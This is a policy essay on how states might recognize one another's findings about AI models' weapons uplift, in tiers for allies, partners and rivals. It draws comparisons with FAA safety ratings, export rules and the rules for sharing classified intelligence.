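# Tiered recognition of AI weapons-risk findings among allies, partners and rivals

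## What it means to recognize another state's finding

Several governments now test advanced AI models to learn how much the models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. These tests require scarce experts, sometimes secret information, and the cooperation of developers, most of whom are in one or two countries. When a strong new model appears, most governments must therefore test it themselves, go without a test, or rely on someone else's. Recognition is a standing commitment by one state to act on another state's findings without repeating the tests.

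Under tiered recognition, a state recognizes other states' findings to different degrees: fully for close allies, within limits for looser partners, and not at all for rivals. For the United States and its allies, the rivals are above all China and Russia. No public agreement of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026. Governments run tests and compare methods, and a few authors have suggested in passing that they should go further. Beyond that, anyone designing such an agreement has to reason from other fields in which states have had to decide whose judgments to accept.

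### What a finding contains

A weapons-risk finding is a conclusion by a national evaluator, the government body that tests AI models, about how much a model would help someone make or use a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The finding concerns uplift, the extra ability a model gives a user beyond what they could do without it. A model that only recites a chemistry textbook gives no uplift to anyone who can get the book. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, makes a similar distinction. It counts help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the public could not get that help elsewhere, and only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

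A clean finding is a finding that a model gives no serious uplift, and an adverse finding is that it does. A state that trusts a mistaken clean finding lets a dangerous model circulate, while a state that trusts a mistaken adverse finding loses the use of a harmless one.

A verdict alone is of little use to another government, which also needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested and in what condition. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give the American evaluator models with reduced or removed safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that keep a public model from answering dangerous questions. An adverse finding about such a model shows what it can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get out of it. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model and both be right,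 if they tested different versions of it or tested it in different conditions.

The finding also has to name the weapons domain, since a model that is useless to a hacker may still help someone grow a pathogen. It has to describe the method, and above all how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to perform at its best, for instance with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts. Specialists call this capability elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a "clean" result more likely. Finally, the finding has to give the result, ideally compared with what people can do without the model, and say how confident the evaluators are in it. Confidence matters most for clean findings, because evaluators can fail to find uplift that exists.

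### Who produces findings

In the United States, the evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, though NIST did not say how many evaluations, if any, took place there. Experts from other agencies can take part.

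The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. By November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A foreign government that wanted to rely on CAISI's findings would now have to get them privately, and would have reason to ask who had the final say over them.

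Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The European Union's counterpart, the European Commission's AI Office, differs in that it helps administer the EU's AI Act, so it both studies models and supervises the companies that make them.

All three belong to an international network that began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In keeping with the new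 name, the members' first guidance document, completed in 2026, covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings under which a model generates its answers, scoring, elicitation and record-keeping. It is meant to make evaluations more comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Recognition requires comparable results, but a member that follows the guidance fully is still not obliged to accept another member's conclusions. The members also treat the network as more than a scientific body. CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

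### Access, evidence and acceptance

People who talk about "sharing" AI test results tend to conflate three things: access to the model, access to the evidence, and acceptance of the conclusion. Suppose, for example, that an American developer builds a model called Heron, and CAISI concludes that Heron would give serious uplift to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The United States is Heron's home state, meaning the state where the developer is based and which can restrict who has access to the model. Japan has to decide how to respond to CAISI's finding.

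Japan might get only access to Heron. The developer lets Japanese evaluators use it for two weeks, and they run their own chemistry tests. They have never seen CAISI's records, and Japan has made no promise about CAISI's conclusion.

Or CAISI might send Japan only the evidence, which is its questions, the transcripts and the scores, so nobody in Japan can run the model. Japanese chemists could then read the transcripts, judge that the questions tested little more than textbook knowledge, and advise their government to do nothing.

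Or Japan might accept the conclusion with neither. CAISI sends one line with Heron's version number, the domain, the verdict and a confidence level. Japan has already promised to treat such a notice as if its own evaluator had written it, so it removes Heron from government computers by that afternoon.

Japan has recognized the American finding only in this last case. Access and evidence make the promise easier to justify, and a prudent government would want a good deal of both first, but they are no substitute for it. If Japan studies each American file and decides for itself every time, it is using American evidence to reach Japanese findings. That may be a good policy, but it saves much less work than recognition would. The joint tests that allies have run since 2024, and their disputes in 2026 over who could use certain American models, were about access and evidence.

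In the weapons domains, the evidence is also the hardest part of a finding to share, even before any of it is classified. Canada's institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarized, argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material such as chemical, biological and cyber test sets, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. A state may therefore have to decide whether to accept a conclusion in the cases where it can see the least evidence for it.

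Two governments can accept the finding that Heron gives serious uplift and still differ over how much risk to bear, because the finding is only a measurement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, made this point in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), describing a common measuring stick along which each country picks its own policy. Japan might ban Heron while Australia only restricts it to vetted users. Both would have recognized the finding, provided that each did what its own rules prescribe for a model with that much uplift.

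### What a finding changes in law

Recognition is worth having only where a finding has consequences, and at present few findings have any that a law prescribes.

The main American instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities, so findings about pathogens or nerve agents have no role in them. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmarking process, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly authorizes no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in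 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. The order contains no provision on foreign findings, so an adverse finding from London would presumably be useful information that the NSA's director could weigh or ignore.

In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than its text suggests. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and could not release it broadly until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress, a critic, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events amount to licensing. The events support the narrower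 conclusion that the US government's view of a model's cyber abilities can decide whether and when the public gets it.

Nobody outside the US government can say what rule it uses to reach a finding about an AI model. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August and did not publish it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. This secrecy is awkward for any ally considering recognition. If Britain offered to act on American findings in return for American action on British ones, it could not tell how much the American commitment was worth.

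European law has firmer duties, and they fall on developers. The AI Act sets extra requirements for makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 56, the AI Office draws up codes of practice for identifying, assessing, managing and reporting "systemic" risks. In 2024, before those codes existed, CSIS expected that the Office might draw on the international network's work in preparing them. Other countries' evaluators could then influence how Europe measures risk, but CSIS described no way for their findings on a particular model to bind the Office.

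Then there are the American bills, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ over who does the testing:

| Bill | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
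| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |

Foreign evaluators are not part of the comparison. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, shows where they might have a role. Large developers would have to explain how they incorporate widely accepted "national, international, and industry" practices, and the network's guidance could qualify. But the verification organizations would be private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Even if a British firm obtained a licence, Washington would be relying on its own licensee, not on a finding by the British state. Six developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026,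 but those auditors' findings would not be state findings either. The pledge is voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A government that wanted to recognize an ally's findings now would thus have to use discretion it already has, for example over exports or the software its agencies buy.

### What others have proposed

*Safer together*, an article from the nonprofit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested shortly before the network's first meeting in November 2024 that members could recognize one another's evaluations. A model tested in one country would then "gain credibility across the entire network", and developers would repeat fewer tests and have lower costs.

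The proposal is two sentences long and omits almost everything a designer needs. "Credibility" might mean a legal duty to admit the model or merely a good reputation. There are no criteria for whose evaluations qualify, and all ten members appear to be treated equally, whatever their resources or their ties to one another. Clean and adverse findings are also treated alike, although almost all the cost savings come from clean ones. The proposal does not cover states outside the network. It is also in tension with a warning elsewhere in the article that institutes relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could suffer badly if a diplomatic quarrel ended the cooperation.

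*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the EU AI Office and the UK's AISI, describes a narrower version. The two bodies would align how they set and measure risk thresholds, with the goal of "mutual risk measurement recognition". This version is more careful because it ties recognition to a shared method and limits it to measurement. It also covers only these two bodies.

### Three tiers

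A tier is a group of states whose findings another state recognizes to the same degree. Close allies are in the full recognition tier, which means a state accepts all of their findings, clean and adverse, in every weapons domain. Under full recognition, if AISI cleared Heron, the United States would treat Heron as cleared.

Partners receive partial recognition, which means a state accepts their findings only within stated limits. For example, a state might accept a partner's conclusions on cyberattacks but not on biology, its adverse findings but not its clean ones, or only findings that come with full test records.

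The state recognizes none of its rivals' findings. It can still read a rival's report, test the claim itself, and act if its own evaluators agree, but it makes no advance commitment. A scheme can also include a common floor, the minimum that every state in it, rivals included, gives and receives.

Recognition need not be equal in both directions. A small country with no testing laboratory might accept every British finding, while Britain accepts hardly any of that country's findings. Existing groups of states also do not fit neatly into tiers. The members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) look like the obvious candidates for full recognition, but New Zealand is not in the evaluators' network. Kenya is in that network but is not a member of the Five Eyes.

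## Choosing the criteria for each tier

No existing group of states has quite the right members for a tiered scheme, so its designer must decide what puts a state in each tier. A government can list its friends, or it can publish a test and admit any state that passes. The US government has done both in other fields. In January 2025 it sorted countries into three groups to decide who could buy advanced AI chips, and since the 1990s it has tested how well other countries supervise their airlines.

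### What each criterion predicts

A government has to judge whether a foreign finding it receives is true and, before exchanging test records with a foreign evaluator, whether the records will leak. A criterion that helps with one of these judgments may be useless for the other.

The evaluator's competence is the best guide to whether a finding is true, especially when the evaluator reports no risk. Even a weak evaluator can usually support a finding of risk by showing what the model produced. A government could measure competence without revealing secrets. Its examiners might train 20 models, teach some of them an obscure but harmless laboratory procedure, and ask the foreign evaluator which ones had learned it. An evaluator that failed this test would probably also miss dangerous skills.

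Such a trial shows what evaluators can discover, but what they report depends on their independence. Where testing is voluntary, developers decide how much access an evaluator gets, so evaluators who want early access to the next model have a reason to be lenient about the current one. Ministers may also want a national champion's model on the market or a foreign competitor's model off it. Both pressures are likely to produce too many clean findings about a country's own models. A strict independence criterion would be awkward for the United States, whose evaluators were supposed to be reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026.

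A state's ability to protect secrets predicts very little about whether its findings are correct, since a state can have excellent security without having any chemists. Security does affect accuracy indirectly, because nobody will send secret test questions to an evaluator that leaks. That evaluator has to rely on public questions, which a model may have seen in training.

How much weight to give alliance membership is harder to decide. Allies often have treaties for handling each other's secrets, and they have little reason to lie about a pathogen that could kill their own citizens. A rival may have a motive to deceive that no measure of competence will reveal, so hostility matters a great deal when judging its findings. But among states that aren't hostile, an alliance is mainly a reason to share evidence. It doesn't make a state better at testing models, and allies whose companies compete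 have commercial reasons to slant their findings.

Reciprocity, the demand that the other state accept your findings in return, is a bargaining position. It doesn't predict whether that state's findings are true or whether it will keep secrets. Demanding it may help persuade a legislature to accept the scheme, but a government mostly hurts itself if it ignores an accurate warning because the sender won't accept warnings in return.

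A single set of tiers that mixes all five criteria will therefore lead to mistakes. The tier should depend mainly on competence and independence, with hostility as a reason for exclusion. The decision about who sees the evidence is separate and should depend mainly on secrecy and alliance.

### A list of friends

The AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation the Biden administration published in January 2025, used a list to sort countries into groups. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced AI chips with almost no restriction. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Most other countries were in a middle group, with caps on the number of chips they could buy.

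The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies could not export the weights of the most powerful closed models to the embargoed countries. In the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in the top group could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards.

Many allies did not make the top group. Two of its 18 places went to Australia and New Zealand, which are not in NATO, so at least 15 of the 31 NATO members besides the United States must have been in the middle group. Poland was in that group, as was Israel, which is not in NATO. Two European commissioners objected publicly that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, and China's commerce ministry promised measures to protect Chinese interests.

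A middle-tier country had two ways to get more chips. Its suppliers could meet strict security and reporting standards, or its government could reach an understanding with Washington. Neither qualified the country for the top tier. Poland, for example, had no published set of requirements it could meet to join the 18 countries in that tier.

The rule never took effect. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. In May the Trump administration announced it would scrap the rule, which the Commerce Department's export bureau called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

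The episode shows how easily one administration can discard another's list, which would matter to an ally that had closed its own biology laboratory because it expected to rely on American findings. It doesn't prove that lists fail, since the critics whom Jenner & Block cite were worried about sales and market share, not about whether the list favored the right countries.

Lists may also suit chips better than they suit findings. A chip exporter mostly wants to know where the chips will end up, and a country's alignment is a rough but reasonable guide to that. It is a much worse guide to whether the country's evaluators have tested a model properly.

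### A test that friends can fail

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needs to know whether foreign airlines that fly to the United States are safe. In its rating program, it assesses the foreign authority that licenses and inspects those airlines rather than the airlines themselves. If the authority is good enough, the country's airlines can apply to fly to the US. Recognizing another country's AI weapons-risk findings is a similar problem, because the FAA is also deciding how far to rely on another government's judgment.

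There are two ratings. Airlines from a Category 1 country may start new services to the United States, and American airlines may sell seats on their flights under American flight codes. Airlines from a Category 2 country keep their existing services but cannot add new ones, and they lose the shared codes. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a single deficiency puts a country in Category 2.

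The standard comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, not from the United States. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight elements its assessors check: aviation law, specific regulations, the state's oversight system, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance of operators, and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO audits states on the same eight elements and had audited 187 states by January 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. A country that distrusts the FAA's verdict can therefore compare it with ICAO's audit.

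Friendly countries fail this test fairly often. The FAA put Israel in Category 2 on 19 December 2008, after an assessment it described as "not related to security issues", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA returns Israel to Category 1 safety upgrade*. Part of the problem was legislation, which the airlines' trade association, IATA (2012), was still urging Israeli lawmakers to speed up in May 2012. Israel regained Category 1 that November, after working through an action plan with the FAA, as International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1* (2012) reported.

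Mexico lost its Category 1 rating on 25 May 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) cited several areas of non-compliance and offered experts to help. Mexico regained the rating on 14 September 2023, after more than two years of joint work described in the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). It may lose the rating again, because a new American audit found 21 gaps that it must close by December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) put the final ruling in February 2027. Mexico has given its regulator more money and 100 new staff to avoid a downgrade, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the German trade site airliners.de.

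Thailand, a treaty ally, waited longest to regain the FAA's Category 1 safety rating. The FAA downgraded it in 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A reassessment that began in November 2024 produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, and it regained Category 1 on 22 April 2025, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, by the Thai regulator, CAAT.

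Rivals can pass the FAA's aviation safety assessments. The April 2025 ratings in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put China in Category 1 and only four entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of small Caribbean states that share one regulator.

This record helps the program's legitimacy, because it is harder for a country in Category 2 to claim that the ratings reward friendship if Israel can fail and China can pass. The downgrades also hurt the United States, since American airlines lost the right to sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. Accepting that loss to fail a friend makes the ratings more believable than they would be if only enemies ever failed.

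The Russian case is less reassuring. The FAA (2022) downgraded Russia on 21 April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when no airline was flying scheduled services between Russia and the United States. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* noted that the agency gave no specific reasons beyond failure to meet ICAO standards. Russia may well have deserved the rating, but an outsider can't tell from the announcement. A program that treats allies fairly could still be unfair to rivals. People already suspected bias in the 1990s, when 24 of the first 50 countries had failed and Graham Warwick reported in Flight that critics were calling the ratings punitive.

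The FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) cites two figures as evidence that the test made flying safer: two-thirds of the authorities the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, while 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. That is encouraging, but the FAA also removes inactive countries from the list, so a country that fails and stops trying to fly to the United States eventually disappears from the statistics.

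The hard part of copying the FAA's program for AI is setting the standard. The FAA could rely on rules that nearly every state had already accepted. The evaluators' network has guidance on how to run and record tests, but no standard that an evaluator must meet to pass. Until one exists, the state that assesses other countries' evaluators also has to write the standard, and an ally that fails will object to that.

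### Certifying countries and grading them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, modeled partly on aviation, that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI models. The organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell those states specialized chips.

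The strictest version requires a state to adopt these trade restrictions in order to be certified itself. Countries usually hope others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but here punishment is the default, and states would have to organize to avoid it. According to the paper, this version would need more political will at the start and could unravel if a major market left.

The design also helps protect secrets, because national regulators inspect their own companies and the international body doesn't have to send foreigners into the leading laboratories. Small states that cannot afford a regulator could ask that body to monitor their companies.

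The organization, though, certifies a system of oversight. A state could have the right laws and honest inspectors and still be wrong about whether Heron, the invented model from the nerve-agent example, helps a chemist. Certification might be a sensible entry requirement for recognition, but it can't replace a trial of the evaluator. Trager and colleagues also point out that the aviation comparison has a weakness, because the major powers mostly want the same thing from air safety, whereas some might use AI monitoring to learn what their rivals' companies can do.

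The second proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), grades countries from S, the best, down to D. The conference is a Beijing-based organization, and the paper comes from its AI committee. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the 2023 certification proposal. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, but also the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI.

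The report covers 24 countries, including the United States, Britain and China but not Russia, and grades each on 22 indicators. It gives no overall grade and states that it does not rank countries, so it does not label any country an "S state". A country gets an S for adversarial testing if its institutions have published both attempts to break particular models and tests of whole systems or agents, and have arrangements for assessing models before release. Fewer than 40% of the countries got an S or an A on this indicator.

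The grading is attractive for assigning tiers because it uses public evidence that anyone can check. For weapons-risk findings, this reliance on public evidence is also its main defect, because an evaluator that does its best work in classified settings will appear to do little. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that an arrangement may exist even if no evidence of it is found, but the grade still falls. The indicators also record whether tests took place, but not whether the testers got the right answer. The indicator on independent verification accepts an assessment by a government authority, regardless of whether a minister can change the result.

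One indicator has "mutual recognition" in its title, but a country can get an A on it without any mutual recognition arrangement if it has joint investigations, rulings against foreign providers and a channel for disputes. A country that has only joined an international recognition arrangement for accreditation bodies gets a D. Anyone building tiers from these grades would first have to check the criteria behind them.

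Still, the report recommends that countries begin with joint evaluations and "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". So a group with strong Chinese representation has publicly favored, in principle, recognition based on shared methods.

### Four invented states

The approaches can give completely different results. In an example with four invented states, examiners give each state's evaluator the blind trial described above, using 20 models, 10 of which have the hidden skill. An evaluator who guessed would get about 10 right.

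Aldmark is a treaty ally with a good AI law and tight security. Its evaluator, which mostly reruns developers' own tests and publishes the results, gets 11 right.

Brevia, which is neutral and has no AI law, scores 19. Its independent university laboratory publishes excellent work on models and agents but has leaked confidential files twice.

Corland is a treaty ally with no AI law. Its evaluators, who score 17, are skilled, secure and free of political interference, and all their work is classified.

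Dovania is a rival with a comprehensive, well-enforced AI law and a long list of published tests. Its evaluator scores 18, but a minister can rewrite the evaluator's findings before publication.

| State | List of friends | Blind trial plus independence | Jurisdictional certification | S-to-D grade for adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldmark | Top | Fails | Certified | B |
| Brevia | Middle | Passes | Not certified | A |
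| Corland | Top | Passes | Not certified | D |
| Dovania | Bottom | Fails | Certified | S |

Dovania is last on the list of friends but first in the public grading, while Corland drops from joint first to last. Certification approves only the two states whose findings nobody should accept unchecked, because it is based on laws and enforcement. These invented facts make the disagreement starker than it would usually be, since good laws and good laboratories often go together. With only 20 models, the gap between 17 and 19 means little, so the trial can show that Aldmark does badly but can't rank the other three.

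The four cases are easier to settle if recognition and access to evidence are separate decisions. Corland gets full recognition and can see the evidence. Brevia's findings are recognized, but it doesn't receive secret test questions. Aldmark can see the evidence and learn from it, but its own findings won't be recognized until its evaluator improves. Dovania gets neither recognition nor access, though with a score of 18 its published work is worth reading.

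### Moving up and down

Evaluators change as experts leave, ministers interfere, and methods that worked on last year's models miss what this year's can do. A recognition scheme needs a way to detect these changes and respond without causing a diplomatic crisis each time.

Under its 2022 terms, the FAA reviews the risk that each Category 1 country presents at least once a year, and whenever new safety information arrives. (The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed further changes, including to the category definitions.) The review considers factors such as complaints, unresolved safety problems, poor ICAO audits and the time since the FAA's last assessment. If something looks wrong, the FAA can warn the foreign authority informally. If the authority doesn't fix the problem, the FAA sends formal notice. While the question is still open, the country's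 airlines can't add services, and the FAA stops accepting approvals from that authority under their bilateral safety agreement.

The assessors then report what they found, and the country can show what it has corrected before the FAA assigns a rating. A country rated Category 2 gets a plan and timetable for correcting its deficiencies, and can ask for a reassessment. According to the Federal Register, the FAA can also skip these steps and change a rating immediately if the safety information justifies it.

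Recovery from a downgrade is slow. Mexico needed a little over two years to regain Category 1, Malaysia almost three and Israel nearly four. When Malaysia regained it in October 2022, the FAA (2022) credited improvements in the country's oversight. An AI scheme could not wait that long, because several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time. But passing legislation and adding experts takes time in any field, so a downgraded evaluator would probably need to regain recognition one domain at a time, starting with its strongest.

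The FAA also distinguishes countries that fail its assessment from those it no longer has regular contact with. It found that its ratings stopped being reliable after two years without regular contact, and it now removes inactive countries from the list instead of leaving them in either category. An AI scheme should do the same, but after a much shorter period. Most states have no evaluator, and putting them in the same tier as a state whose evaluator had falsified a result would be inaccurate and insulting.

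When a state loses confidence in a foreign evaluator, it must decide what to do about the clean findings it has already accepted, some of them on models that millions of people use. Aviation offers no good answer, since existing flights continue when the FAA downgrades a country. The state should retest the models that received clean findings, starting with the most capable, because a weak evaluator's clean findings are the ones most likely to be wrong. Old adverse findings can wait longer. A state that relies on others' findings therefore needs to keep its own laboratories open so that it can retest models.

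## Sharing classified evidence among close allies

Governments rarely promise to act on a warning they can't examine, especially one about nerve agents or nuclear weapons. A close ally will probably want to see at least some of the evidence before it fully recognizes a finding, and much of that evidence is secret. Allies could share it through their existing intelligence-exchange arrangements, which are good at controlling who sees a secret but much less useful for judging whether a finding is right.

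### Why the evidence is secret

To measure uplift, evaluators need to know which steps in making a weapon or carrying out an attack have stopped real groups. The people who know this best often work for intelligence agencies or weapons laboratories, and their knowledge would be useful to such groups. Test questions are also sensitive, because a good question identifies a real obstacle and a marked answer shows how to overcome it. The model may also be unreleased, and a stolen copy without safeguards would be valuable to criminals and competing companies.

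*AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that only government bodies cleared to handle sensitive information can carry out some national security evaluations.

The American government has also become less willing to publish. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

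*Looking ahead* favors mutual recognition between the EU AI Office and Britain's AISI, but it puts evaluations that need sensitive information or access to models under "separation", its heading for work that each body should do alone. It gives pre-release tests for national security threats as an example. One of the few published proposals for recognition therefore leaves out most of the findings that a weapons-risk scheme would exist to handle.

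### How a secret file reaches an ally

Suppose CAISI wants to send its classified file on the invented model Heron to AISI in London.

The two governments first need to have agreed how to protect each other's secrets. They usually do this through a general security agreement, a treaty in which each promises to guard the other's classified information to agreed standards. The United States has such agreements with about 72 countries, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University. These agreements typically define what counts as classified, limit how highly classified the shared information can be, restrict transfers to third parties and require an investigation after a leak. Each side can also send experts to inspect the other's security. Britain's agreement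 with France, which the UK government has published, obliges each country to supply details of its security rules on request so that their standards stay comparable.

A general security agreement does not oblige either side to share anything, and the United States has them with 72 partners, so having one is hardly a sign of special closeness. The DSCU textbook gives the American position as a formula: benefit to the United States plus adequate protection equals potential access. The agreement provides the protection, but officials still have to find a benefit.

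Next, whoever reads the file in London needs a security clearance. Among allies, the reader's own government generally does the vetting and assures the other government that the reader is cleared to the right level. Britain will consider vetting contractors for access to foreign secrets only if it already has an agreement or understanding with the country concerned, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021).

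Even a reader with a security clearance may be denied access because of their citizenship. Under NATO's rules, citizens of countries outside the alliance can see its classified information only with the consent of the member or NATO body that produced it. AI institutes compete worldwide for a small number of specialists, so the person at AISI who best understands the test might be a citizen of a non-NATO country and unable to read about it.

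The American side must then decide whether to release the file, and the rules depend on whose classified information it contains. For military secrets, the National Disclosure Policy sets the highest classification level that each foreign government may receive in each category of information, and an interagency committee considers exceptions. For intelligence, the main text is *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency, so a file based only on its own tests would probably fall outside both sets of rules and come under the general executive order on classified information. If the file quoted a National Security Agency report, the intelligence rules would apply to that report.

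Under the directive, markings show who may see a document. "REL TO", followed by a list of countries, means that an authorized holder can pass the document to those governments without asking its author again. "NOFORN" means that no foreign national may see it. If only part of a document is too sensitive, the author should separate that part, for example with a "tearline", so that the rest can go to the ally. Officials can also let a foreign reader see a document but not keep a copy. Agencies generally have seven working days to answer a routine request, and they must justify a refusal in writing.

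That would be fast enough for many AI findings, but disclosure decisions involving advanced military technology can require approval from several offices. In 2024 Congress asked the Defense Department to assess how well its processes were working. Department officials told the Government Accountability Office that they had carried out 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026 (*Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure*, 2026).

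ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* sets the conditions for releasing intelligence. Release must bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as information of similar value in return, and officials generally need confidence that the recipient is able and willing to protect the material. They usually withhold anything that would identify a source. They also generally don't give a country intelligence about itself, unless it helped to produce the intelligence or the benefit to the United States is clear and overriding. If American intelligence contributed to an adverse finding on a French company's AI model, France would need the evidence more than any other ally, yet officials might hesitate to send it because it concerned France.

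Once the file reaches London, AISI can read it but must follow originator control, the rule that a state may not pass on shared classified information without the consent of the state that produced it. The United States follows the same rule for British secrets and may not use them for a purpose that Britain hasn't approved. An AI institute would soon run into this restriction. If AISI sent transcripts to Washington so that CAISI could check a finding, CAISI might need British permission to show them to the developer, who would need them to fix the model.

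Consent to share evidence becomes harder to get as more countries contribute to it. If a finding combines American intelligence, British tests and Australian expertise, all three governments may have to agree before Canada can see the whole file.

Even the Five Eyes countries withhold some intelligence from each other. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) urged American intelligence agencies to stop applying the NOFORN restriction to Five Eyes representatives working inside them. Allies may also be losing confidence that the United States will give them information "without conditions or filters". The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* gave this as one likely reason for Sweden's plan to create a new foreign intelligence agency.

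### The inner circle depends on the weapon

The Five Eyes are an obvious inner circle for sharing evidence, but fewer allies can receive evidence about nuclear weapons. The ODNI directive excludes Restricted Data, the legal category that includes the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns their military use. American officials can share either kind only under an agreement for cooperation that meets the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so a REL TO marking isn't enough, even for the closest allies.

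Britain has the broadest of these agreements. In 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the United States could exchange weapons design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. They extended it indefinitely in 2024. NATO members can receive some American and British atomic information, marked ATOMAL. Australia and New Zealand are outside NATO, and neither has an agreement as broad as Britain's.

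Restricted Data is secret because of its subject, whoever writes it. If Heron worked out part of a weapons design on its own, its answer could arguably be Restricted Data as soon as Heron produced it. An Australian scientist who had helped write the test might then not be allowed to see the result.

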